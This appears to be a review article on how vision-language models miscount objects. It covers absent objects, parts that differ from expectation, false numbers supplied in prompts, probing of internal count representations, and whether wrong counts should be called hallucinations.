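| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95.6 | 20.9 | 60.5 |
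| Qwen3.5-122B | 90.8 | 47.9 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.0 | 42.3 | 76.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | 72.8 | 23.3 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.4 | 69.9 | 67.5 |

In *Give the Model a Finger*, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest score on absent objects, 55.2%, and the highest on the wrong number of parts, 73.6%. It was one of the two strongest models at counting, yet it failed on 112 of 250 questions where the answer was zero.

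Those 112 failures also affect the overall ranking. HoloCount's overall score weights every question equally, and a tenth of the questions are null-target. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 96% on them, as Qwen3-VL-8B did, its overall score would have been about 78.8% instead of 74.7%. It would then have finished ahead of the leader, Qwen3.5-397B, which scored 76.9%.

### Do stronger models really invent more?

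Smaller or older open models often beat advanced proprietary ones when asked to count objects that are not in the image, which Deng and colleagues call an "inverse performance paradox." They suggest that heavy training to describe scenes in detail and find objects has made the advanced models overconfident about any visual signal, and that larger models are therefore less likely to answer zero.

The results support only part of this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is proprietary and scored 97.2%, ahead of nearly every open model. Size doesn't seem to be the cause either. In the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3.5 families, the largest model scored in these comparisons beat the smallest, by 1.6 points in Qwen3-VL and 3.2 points in each of the other two. Gemma3 showed no consistent trend, scoring 80.4% at 4 billion parameters, 72.8% at 12 billion and 87.2% at 27 billion.

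The evidence for a difference between generations is better, though the difference doesn't hold for every model family. The Qwen3.5 models mostly count better than the earlier Qwen3-VL models but did worse on absent objects, scoring 86% to 91% compared with 96% to 98%. Kimi improved slightly, from 94.4% in version 2.5 to 95.6% in version 2.6. Both of the large failures that Deng and colleagues cite come from the Gemini 3 series, so they may reflect something particular to that series more than a side effect of models becoming stronger.

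The proposed cause is also untested. A proper test would compare the same model before and after training on detailed description, and nobody has done this. There are at least three other possibilities:

- The program marks any reply without a number as wrong. If a model answers "None", it gets no credit, although it has correctly rejected the object. The instruction to reply with an integer should prevent this, but Deng and colleagues don't report how many wrong replies contained no number.
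- A model may apply a word too broadly and count something similar. Gemini 3 Flash's 67.5% on lookalikes, below the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, would fit this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did even worse on lookalikes, however, and hardly ever failed on absent objects.
- Reasoning before answering may turn up a doubtful candidate that a quick look would have missed. Reasoning raised the overall accuracy of the Qwen3.5 models by 10.6 to 15.4 points, but Deng and colleagues don't break this gain down by subset.

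The high scores also need some caution, because a model that answers zero to everything would get 100% on null-target questions, just as a model that always says no never produces a false yes. The benchmark doesn't show how often each model answers zero about objects that are present. This probably isn't a serious problem for Qwen3-VL-32B, which gave the exact count on 84.1% of the plain questions, but there is more doubt about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did so on 68.1%.

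A direct test of whether counting questions cause models to invent objects would ask both "Is there a…?" and "How many…?" about the same absent objects, but HoloCount doesn't do this. A rough comparison is possible for Qwen3-VL-8B. It answered 3.6% of HoloCount's null-target questions incorrectly, and its false-yes rates in the study by Xie and colleagues were 1.1% on COCO and 2.4% on Objects365. Some of HoloCount's absent objects were chosen to suit the scene, so a slightly higher error rate is expected there even if the wording has no effect. Asking "how many?", which assumes the object is present, therefore seems to do little harm, at least for this model. LLaVA's 95% success with random absent objects, in the 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, also suggests that the harm is small.

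None of these studies includes Gemini 4, which Roboflow places near the top of its November counting test, so it isn't known whether Gemini 4 shares Gemini 3's weakness on absent objects.

### Numbers supplied by expectation

A model that says a three-legged cat has four legs has counted a leg that isn't there. But HoloCount doesn't record which wrong number a model gave, so its prior-conflict scores don't show whether the model relied on what cats normally look like or simply miscounted. Deng and colleagues credit Gemini 3's success to a mechanism that favours the image over prior knowledge, but better perception of small details would explain it equally well.

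Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, recorded the wrong numbers that models gave. They slightly altered familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo, and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" They wrote down in advance the answer a model would give for each picture if it relied on common knowledge.

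Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini all recognised the ordinary versions and counted the parts in them without a mistake. The table shows the models' average accuracy on the altered versions.

| Subject | Change | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1% |
| Board grids, such as Sudoku and Go | One row or column more or fewer | 2.3% |
| Logos | A changed number of stripes, circles or points | 6.1% |
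| National flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.3% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4% |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.3% |
| Optical illusions | Half altered so that the textbook answer is wrong | 50.9% |

The paper's headline figure, 17.05%, is the average of all seven. It overstates how well the models count, because the optical illusions come with yes/no questions, on which guessing scores 50%. Without the optical illusions, the average is 11.4%.

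On average, 75.7% of the answers matched common knowledge instead of the image. These errors are too regular to be ordinary miscounts, especially since the same models counted the unaltered versions perfectly. When Vo and colleagues printed the subject's name on the picture, such as "Adidas" above the four-striped logo, accuracy fell by another two to six points.

The patterned grids show that the expectation can also come from the picture itself. The number of circles or tally marks in each cell follows from its position, except in one cell. Models can't have memorised these grids, because Vo and colleagues invented them, but 56% of the wrong answers were the number that would fit the surrounding pattern.

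Only some of these errors count something that is not in the image. A model does this when it counts 32 pieces on a chessboard with 31. When it counts four legs on a five-legged puma, it misses a leg that is there. All the altered animals had an extra leg, so the most striking result in the study is about overlooking things, though both kinds of error may have the same cause.

**The models also failed yes/no questions about the same pictures.** Vo and colleagues asked questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" All five models answered these questions correctly for every ordinary picture, but they were right for only 25.1% of the altered ones, about half of what guessing would score. A yes/no question therefore exposed the problem as well as a counting question did, provided that it was about the right detail and someone had altered the picture first, as with the edited photographs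 used for presence questions.

These yes/no questions name the expected number, so a general tendency to answer yes could explain some of the failures. Asking whether the five-legged puma has five legs would have helped to distinguish this tendency from a bias towards the expected number.

### Can models be made to look harder?

When Vo and colleagues removed the background, accuracy rose by 21.1 points, to 38.1%, and the share of expected answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. They conclude that the background prompts the model to fall back on the expected answer. That may be right, but it is also easier to count things in a picture with less in it. For some of the abstract subjects, Vo and colleagues changed the surroundings so much that the image no longer looked like the familiar subject.

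Expected answers fell by about 41 points, but correct answers rose by only 21, so roughly half of the answers that moved away from the expected number moved to another wrong one. The expected answers had partly hidden the models' inability to count these details reliably.

Vo and colleagues have some evidence that the information reaches the model. A simple classifier they trained on the output of vision encoders identified the number of legs correctly 95.3% of the time, so the language model may be failing to use what the encoder provides. However, a classifier trained for this one task can use information that is hard for a general model to use.

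On the questions used to analyze reasoning length, accuracy rose to about 40% as the number of reasoning tokens increased, then declined. Models may reason longest about the hardest pictures, so the decline doesn't prove that extra reasoning lowered accuracy. o3 answered 36% of the questions without any reasoning. When o4-mini could write code to crop and enlarge the picture, it did so for only 30% of the questions, and its accuracy rose by 1.9 points. Telling models to check their answers, telling them to rely only on the image, and showing them examples of altered pictures all made little difference.

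Models trained to point at or count objects, such as Molmo-72B, did better, averaging 36.0%. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

Vo and colleagues also found that larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral tended to do worse than smaller ones, perhaps because they have learned more about what things usually look like. HoloCount reports the opposite for Qwen2.5-VL, whose score on pictures with the wrong number of parts rises from 20.9% for the 7B version to 31.3% for 32B and 36.8% for 72B. The two studies used different pictures, and neither tested enough models to settle whether size makes this problem worse.

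The extreme figures date from 2025. GPT-5 and Grok 4 did similarly badly when Vo and colleagues tested them, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's 73.6% on HoloCount suggests that some models have since become much better at noticing an unusual number of parts. That comparison is also inexact, and it may favor Gemini because a Google model generated HoloCount's pictures.

### Numbers supplied by the prompt

A user can also state the wrong number. The prompt "Describe the four waterlilies in the image" assumes that the image contains four waterlilies. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests how models respond to such a prompt when the image contains only three.

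The researchers tested LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, three open models with about 7 billion parameters each. They first asked each model how many of a given object were in an image, and kept only the images for which it gave the correct number, $N$. They then asked the model to describe the $N + k$ objects, with $k$ from 1 to 5. Any model that accepted the false number had therefore already counted the objects correctly.

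When the picture showed two to four objects, the models usually corrected the false number in the prompt, but they repeated it in about 20% to 40% of cases, mostly when it was only one too high. When the picture showed more than four, they repeated it in 80% to 90% of cases, and how far off the number was hardly mattered, so models would readily describe fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine.

Low confidence partly explains why models go along with the prompt. When asked the plain counting question, Qwen2-VL gave the correct number a high probability for up to four objects. From five objects upwards, some of that probability shifted to neighbouring numbers, much like the bands Che and colleagues found. But the correlation between these probabilities and going along with the prompt was only 0.46 for Janus-Pro, 0.37 for Qwen2-VL and 0.10 for LLaVA-OneVision. Uncertainty about neighbouring numbers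 also can't explain answers far from the correct number, such as fifty-nine cats.

A model that writes "the four waterlilies" may just be repeating the user's number without inventing any objects. The rates above can't separate the two, because they measure only which number the answer contains. The researchers give examples in which the model describes the extra objects in detail, but they don't count how often this happens.

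### Where the copying happens

To find the cause, the researchers examined the models' attention heads, the units within each layer that pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. They disabled one head at a time by replacing its output with an average and recorded how often the model switched from the false number to the true one. They then disabled the most influential heads together, three in Qwen2-VL and ten in each of the other two models.

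| | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the false number, before | 42.6% | 56.5% | 64.1% |
| Repeats the false number, after | 1.4% | 3.2% | 10.2% |
| Gives the true number, before | 45.7% | 37.7% | 30.5% |
| Gives the true number, after | 77.8% | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| Plain counting accuracy, before | 76.9% | 78.5% | 80.3% |
| Plain counting accuracy, after | 81.2% | 79.3% | 79.4% |

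Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers had a much smaller effect. In LLaVA-OneVision, for instance, it lowered the rate of repeating the false number only to 37.8%. This is strong evidence that these particular heads carry the false number from the prompt into the answer. It is stronger than a correlation because disabling them changed the behaviour, while plain counting stayed about the same or improved.

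Many of the influential heads are in the first layer, before the model has done much to combine the text with the image. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL use different vision encoders but the same underlying language model, Qwen2. They have the same two most influential heads and share five of the top ten. The copying therefore probably comes from the language model, not from the parts that process images.

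The same heads also affect answers about colour. When the prompt gave an object the wrong colour, disabling them cut the share of answers that accepted it from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro. The heads seem to copy details from the user's text more generally, which would help to explain why misleading passages lowered counting scores so sharply in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

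Models differ in how they change once the copying stops. LLaVA-OneVision's attention to the image increased by 12 percentage points in the most affected layer, and this is also the model whose plain counting improved. In Janus-Pro the increase was less than four points, and the main change was that it stopped reproducing the form of the prompt. All three models are small by current standards, and larger ones may handle a false number differently.

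The researchers also ran POPE before and after the change. LLaVA-OneVision stayed at 89.3%, Qwen2-VL rose from 85.0% to 86.0%, and Janus-Pro rose from 86.3% to 87.3%. The models went from accepting a false number about half of the time to almost never doing so, but their POPE scores changed by at most one point. POPE's questions don't state anything false about the picture, so these heads have little to copy.

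## Is a wrong count a hallucination or a failure to perceive?

A model that answers "17" for a picture of 19 apples may have overlooked two apples or estimated the number without counting, rather than invented anything. The main objection to the term "number hallucination" is that counting is a separate skill, so counting badly is weak evidence that a model tends to report things that aren't there.

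People estimate too. *NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises psychological research showing that people recognise up to four objects quickly and almost without error. Beyond four, their estimates follow Weber's law, so the typical error grows in proportion to the number. Someone who is usually off by 10% will be off by about two for 19 apples and by ten for 100. Nobody would call it a hallucination if that person estimated 17 apples when there were 19.

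Models also seem to be better at estimating numbers than at counting exactly. Fu and colleagues asked models to choose from twelve numbers between 1 and 100, with wide gaps between the larger ones. Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly for 84% of the pictures, but it counted exactly right in only 11% of the crowded photographs in *Give the Model a Finger*. Fu and colleagues' pictures were simpler, but the gaps also help, since a rough estimate is enough to tell 46 from 74. When the model chose wrongly, it was off by 31% on average, roughly the distance to the next lower option.

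The comparison with people has limits. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) points out that people also count larger sets one by one, and the five people in the mirror tests by Lu and colleagues were off by only 0.04 on average. Weber's law can account for errors made at a quick glance, but the models were under no time pressure.

Someone who had only glanced would probably also say "about 17". But Zhang and colleagues told models to answer with a single number, and HoloCount's prompt does the same, so a model cannot express doubt. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), a study of language models, reserves "hallucination" for confidently incorrect answers. Of the first authors it surveyed, 95.8% agreed that hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only 16.7% reported having done so. If a hallucination must be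 confident, a wrong number in reply to such a prompt may or may not be one.

### Any statement that conflicts with the image

Zhang and colleagues take the opposing view and define number hallucination regardless of its cause. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) goes further and defines hallucination as any inconsistency with the input or with established world knowledge. *HalluScope* (2026) classes wrong counts as "perception-level" hallucinations, along with wrong colours and misread text. Under that scheme, a wrong count can be both a hallucination and a failure to perceive.

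The survey describes its definition as consistent with the psychological meaning of hallucination, which is perception without an external stimulus. This consistency is hard to accept in the apple example, because all 17 apples the model reported could be real.

The broad definition is easy to apply because it requires only the image and the answer. It also suits a shopkeeper who orders stock based on the count, since a wrong count loses money whatever its cause. But it treats undercounts and overcounts the same, even though an undercount may include no false object, while an overcount must include one or count a real object twice.

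Separate labels can preserve that difference. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination broadly, as content that the image contradicts or doesn't support. Its annotators label each false passage as an invention, a mischaracterisation, misread text, a miscount or something else. Under its rules, a description can leave out apples without error, but giving a wrong total is an error. Expressions of uncertainty such as "it looks like" don't count as hallucinations.

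When the annotators' labels differed from the intended ones, the types they mainly mixed up were invention and mischaracterisation. A model that calls parsley broccoli, for example, could be inventing broccoli or misdescribing parsley. Miscounting seems to have been easier to distinguish from the other types, so a benchmark can call wrong counts hallucinations and still report them separately.

### Numbers that come from expectation

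A middle position reserves "hallucination" for counts that come from expectation instead of the image. It builds on the distinction in *HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) between "language hallucination", which forms without relevant visual input, and "visual illusion", which misinterprets what the image shows. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes this as a conflict between the model's stored knowledge and its reading of the image. On this view, a model hallucinates if it reports four legs on a five-legged puma, but not if it counts 17 apples when there are 19.

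To separate hallucination from failure to perceive, Guan and colleagues ask the same question about an original image and an edited copy. If the model is right about the original and repeats its answer for the copy, they attribute the error to language hallucination. By this method, 22% of GPT-4V's failures were language hallucinations, 46% were visual illusions and 32% were mixed or uncertain.

All of their questions have yes/no answers, which weakens the test. When an edit reverses the correct answer, a model that was right before and wrong afterwards must have given the same answer twice. It may have relied on memory, but it may also have failed to detect the edit or have a bias towards answering yes. Counting questions, like those in the tests by Vo and colleagues, separate these explanations better because many wrong numbers are possible and only one of them is the number expected from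 memory.

The middle position doesn't separate invented objects from missed ones, because it covers the puma's overlooked leg but not a shadow that a model mistakes for a twentieth apple. It is also hard to apply to ordinary photographs. Unlike a cat's legs, the apples in a bowl have no standard number, so nobody can write down the expected answer in advance.

### Can the right count be read from inside the model?

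Another way to find the cause is to look for the correct count inside a model that gives the wrong one. Researchers do this with a probe, a small classifier that they train separately from the model:

1. They show the model many pictures with known counts and record its activations, the long list of numbers that one of its layers produces for each picture.
2. They train the probe to predict the true count from those activations, without changing the model.
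3. They test the probe on new pictures. If it does well, the activations contain information about the count.

In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) did this for four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their main test pictures show one to nine objects on a white background. They trained one probe to predict the true count, a second to predict the model's answer, and a third to predict whether that answer was wrong.

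Three of the four probe designs generally reached an F1 above 80% for the true count, and nearly 100% for Qwen3-VL-8B. InternVL2-1B answered correctly for only 24% to 30% of these pictures. The probes could also read the true count in earlier layers than the model's own answer, which suggests that the correct information is present before the model selects a number.

However, the probes may have detected something simpler than a count, such as the total area the objects cover. The objects have a fixed size and don't overlap, so that area nearly determines their number. Fu and colleagues also found number signals early in the vision encoder, but they used equal-sized dots, so their result has the same weakness.

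In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) avoided this by using Go boards. Their models had to count the black stones, while a varying number of white stones made the total covered area a poor guide to the answer. They trained a small model from scratch to count up to 49 stones in pictures and up to 99 characters in text. It counted perfectly within those limits, but its accuracy on pictures fell to zero at 50 or more stones, although it had learned the words for the larger numbers. Many of its wrong answers were 49, 5 or 6.

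Their probe looks at one square at a time and decides whether it holds a black stone. They then add up its decisions:

$$N_H = \sum_{i=1}^{L} f(z_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the vision encoder's output for square $i$, $L$ is the number of squares, and $f$ is 1 if the probe detects a black stone and 0 if it doesn't. This sum matched the true count up to 120 stones.

Pang and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-VL-32B on smaller boards with up to 20 black stones. The model's counts were close to guesswork above eight stones, while the probe's sum was off by less than 0.1 stones on average. The information remained readable with over 99% accuracy through the first 40 layers of the language model. They conclude that the model fails to turn a quantity it has encoded into the right number word.

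The result rules out the explanation that the model can't see the stones. It is weaker evidence that the model represents the total, because the probe finds individual stones and the researchers add them up. A person can point to every stone on a board without knowing how many there are.

A comparison test comes closer to showing that the small model has some information about the total. The task was to decide whether a board and a line of text contained the same number of items. For 50 to 99 stones, the model was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the numbers in the unequal pairs were far apart, a rough estimate might have been enough.

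### Why a readable count may go unused

A probe shows that information can be read from a model's activations, but the model may never use that information. Researchers therefore also change the activations to see whether the answer changes.

Pang and colleagues hid one to five stones from the small model's later processing. With up to four hidden, the answer almost always fell by exactly the number hidden. This is good evidence that the model's count depends on the signals from those stones. But the test covered only boards with up to 49 stones, which the model already counted perfectly, so it doesn't show what happens to these signals when the count is wrong.

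El-Shangiti and colleagues tested wrong counts directly, in InternVL2-1B. They pushed the activations away from the model's answer $\hat{y}$ and towards the true count $y$, in the direction

$$d = \frac{w_y - w_{\hat{y}}}{\lVert w_y - w_{\hat{y}} \rVert}$$

where $w_c$ is the list of weights the probe uses to recognise the number $c$. On the set of pictures where this helped most, accuracy rose from about 27% to 46%, while pushing in random directions didn't help. The direction can therefore influence the answer. But choosing it requires knowing the true count, so the experiment doesn't show that the model had found the right answer and then failed to give it. Even with this help, more than half of the answers were still wrong.

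They also built a correction method that doesn't need the true count once its probe is trained. When the probe predicts an error, the method prompts the model again and tells it that its answer was definitely wrong. This raised accuracy by 5.3 points on average and by 15.6 at most, and also helped on real photographs. In the case with the largest gain, repeating the question for every picture worked slightly better, so the probe wasn't needed there.

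The results for InternVL2-1B are more informative. Questioning only the answers flagged by the probe helped on all four synthetic sets, while questioning every answer helped on only one, so the probe had evidently found a real sign of error. The model's accuracy still reached only 31% to 35%, so questioning didn't enable it to use most of the information the probes could detect.

The most direct evidence that such information can be used comes from Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*. They traced counting errors in seven models to the step that turns the last layer's activations into words. Retraining only the output layer improved accuracy by up to 21%, and they also report consistent improvements on real-world datasets. The new output layer works much like a probe, except that it produces the model's actual answer, so the original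 layer must have failed to use some of the information available to it.

Together, these studies support the objection that counting is a separate skill. A model can register every object and still give the wrong number, which is neither a hallucination nor a failure to perceive. The evidence is strongest for small sets of simple, separate objects. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that hidden or camouflaged objects could cause errors at an earlier stage, so this explanation may not hold for a crowded photograph.

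### What does a detector's help show?

In *GroundCount*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026) tried to supply the missing information with a separate object detector, YOLOv13x, which draws a box around each object it finds. They added its results to the model's prompt as text. For a photograph of five skateboarders, one line reads "person 5 upper-right: 0.93", where 0.93 is the detector's confidence.

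They tested five small open models on the counting questions from PhD, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues. Each question asks whether a stated number is right. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | 74.7 | 81.3 |
| R-4B | 73.7 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 69.4 | 75.6 |
| Molmo2-4B | 67.4 | 74.9 |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 64.0 | 62.5 |

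Four models gained between 6.2 and 7.5 points with the list, while the fifth got slightly worse. Those four all beat the detector alone, which scored 72.8%. They must have improved on its list, perhaps by rejecting false detections or noticing objects it had missed.

Chen and colleagues conclude that counting failures come from a basic difficulty in combining spatial information with meaning. The experiment can't establish that, because the list provides both the objects' locations and, through its numbering, their total, since "person 5" is the last person on the list. It would therefore help a model that couldn't see the people as well as one that saw them but couldn't count them. Removing the numbers and shuffling the lines would help to distinguish these two failures.

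The models also appear to rely on the list too much. When the researchers lowered the detector's confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, the list included more false detections, and accuracy fell for every model. Molmo2-4B dropped by 16.9 points, to well below its score without the list. Some of the original gain may therefore come from copying a count that was usually right. *GroundCount* provides good evidence that a detector can make a counting system more accurate, but little evidence about whether the original errors were hallucinations.

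### Three questions about one object

A tester without access to a model's activations can still learn a good deal by asking about the same object in three ways. For chairs, the prompts are "Is there a chair in the image?", "How many chairs are there?" and "Describe this image in detail." Each should go in a separate conversation, because a model's earlier answers can influence later ones. The tester also needs to know the actual number of chairs.

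The table shows how to read some of the possible results for a photograph without chairs and another with four.

| Chairs in the image | "Is there a chair?" | "How many?" | Description | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 2 | No chairs | Invention prompted by the counting question |
| 0 | No | 0 | Mentions a chair | Invention while describing |
| 0 | Yes | 2 | Mentions chairs | Invention, or a lookalike such as a stool |
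| 0 | Yes | 0 | No chairs | Habit of saying yes |
| 4 | Yes | 3 | Mentions chairs | Weak counting |
| 4 | Yes | 6 | Mentions chairs | Ambiguous |
| 4 | No | 4 | Mentions chairs | Wrong "no", despite detecting the chairs |
| 4 | No | 0 | No chairs | Failure to perceive the chairs |

Suppose a model answers "no" when asked whether a photograph contains any chairs, but answers "four" when asked how many there are. If the photograph has no chairs, the "no" is right and the count is made up. If it has four, the mistake is the "no". A tester who doesn't know what is in the photograph can tell only that at least one of the answers is wrong.

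When a model answers "yes" to whether an absent object is present and also gives a positive count of it, the two answers together are stronger evidence of a false report than either alone, since a habit of saying yes can't produce a number. They still don't reveal the cause. The model may have mistaken a stool for a chair, which is closer to misdescribing a real object than to making one up.

Testing many pictures helps here. Suppose a model answers 1,000 pairs of questions about absent objects, with 24 false yeses and 36 positive counts. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, they would coincide in about

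$$1000 \times 0.024 \times 0.036 \approx 0.9$$

pictures. If they coincide in 20, something in those pictures, such as a lookalike, is probably misleading the model. If they hardly ever coincide, the wording of the questions is a more likely cause. Separate error rates from two benchmarks can't show this, because they don't reveal whether the same pictures caused both errors.

When a model correctly answers "yes" to whether an object is present but gives the wrong count, the error usually indicates weak counting, especially if the count is slightly too low. But if the wrong count matches a familiar number, as with the puma's legs, expectation is the better explanation.

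Rewording the question can help distinguish a hallucination from a failure to perceive. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* separates errors that at least one rewording corrects from errors that persist through every rewording, and finds that about ten rewordings are enough for stable labels. In counting, answers that vary among 17, 18 and 20 would suggest that the model is estimating, while "four legs" every time would suggest a fixed expectation. However, a stable wrong answer could also mean that the model overlooks the same half-hidden apple each time.

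A count of six chairs when there are four is the hardest result to interpret. The model may have counted two chairs twice, included two stools, misjudged the total or invented two chairs, and it would give the same answers to all three questions in each case. Asking the model to mark each chair, as in *Give the Model a Finger*, can help distinguish these errors if it points accurately.
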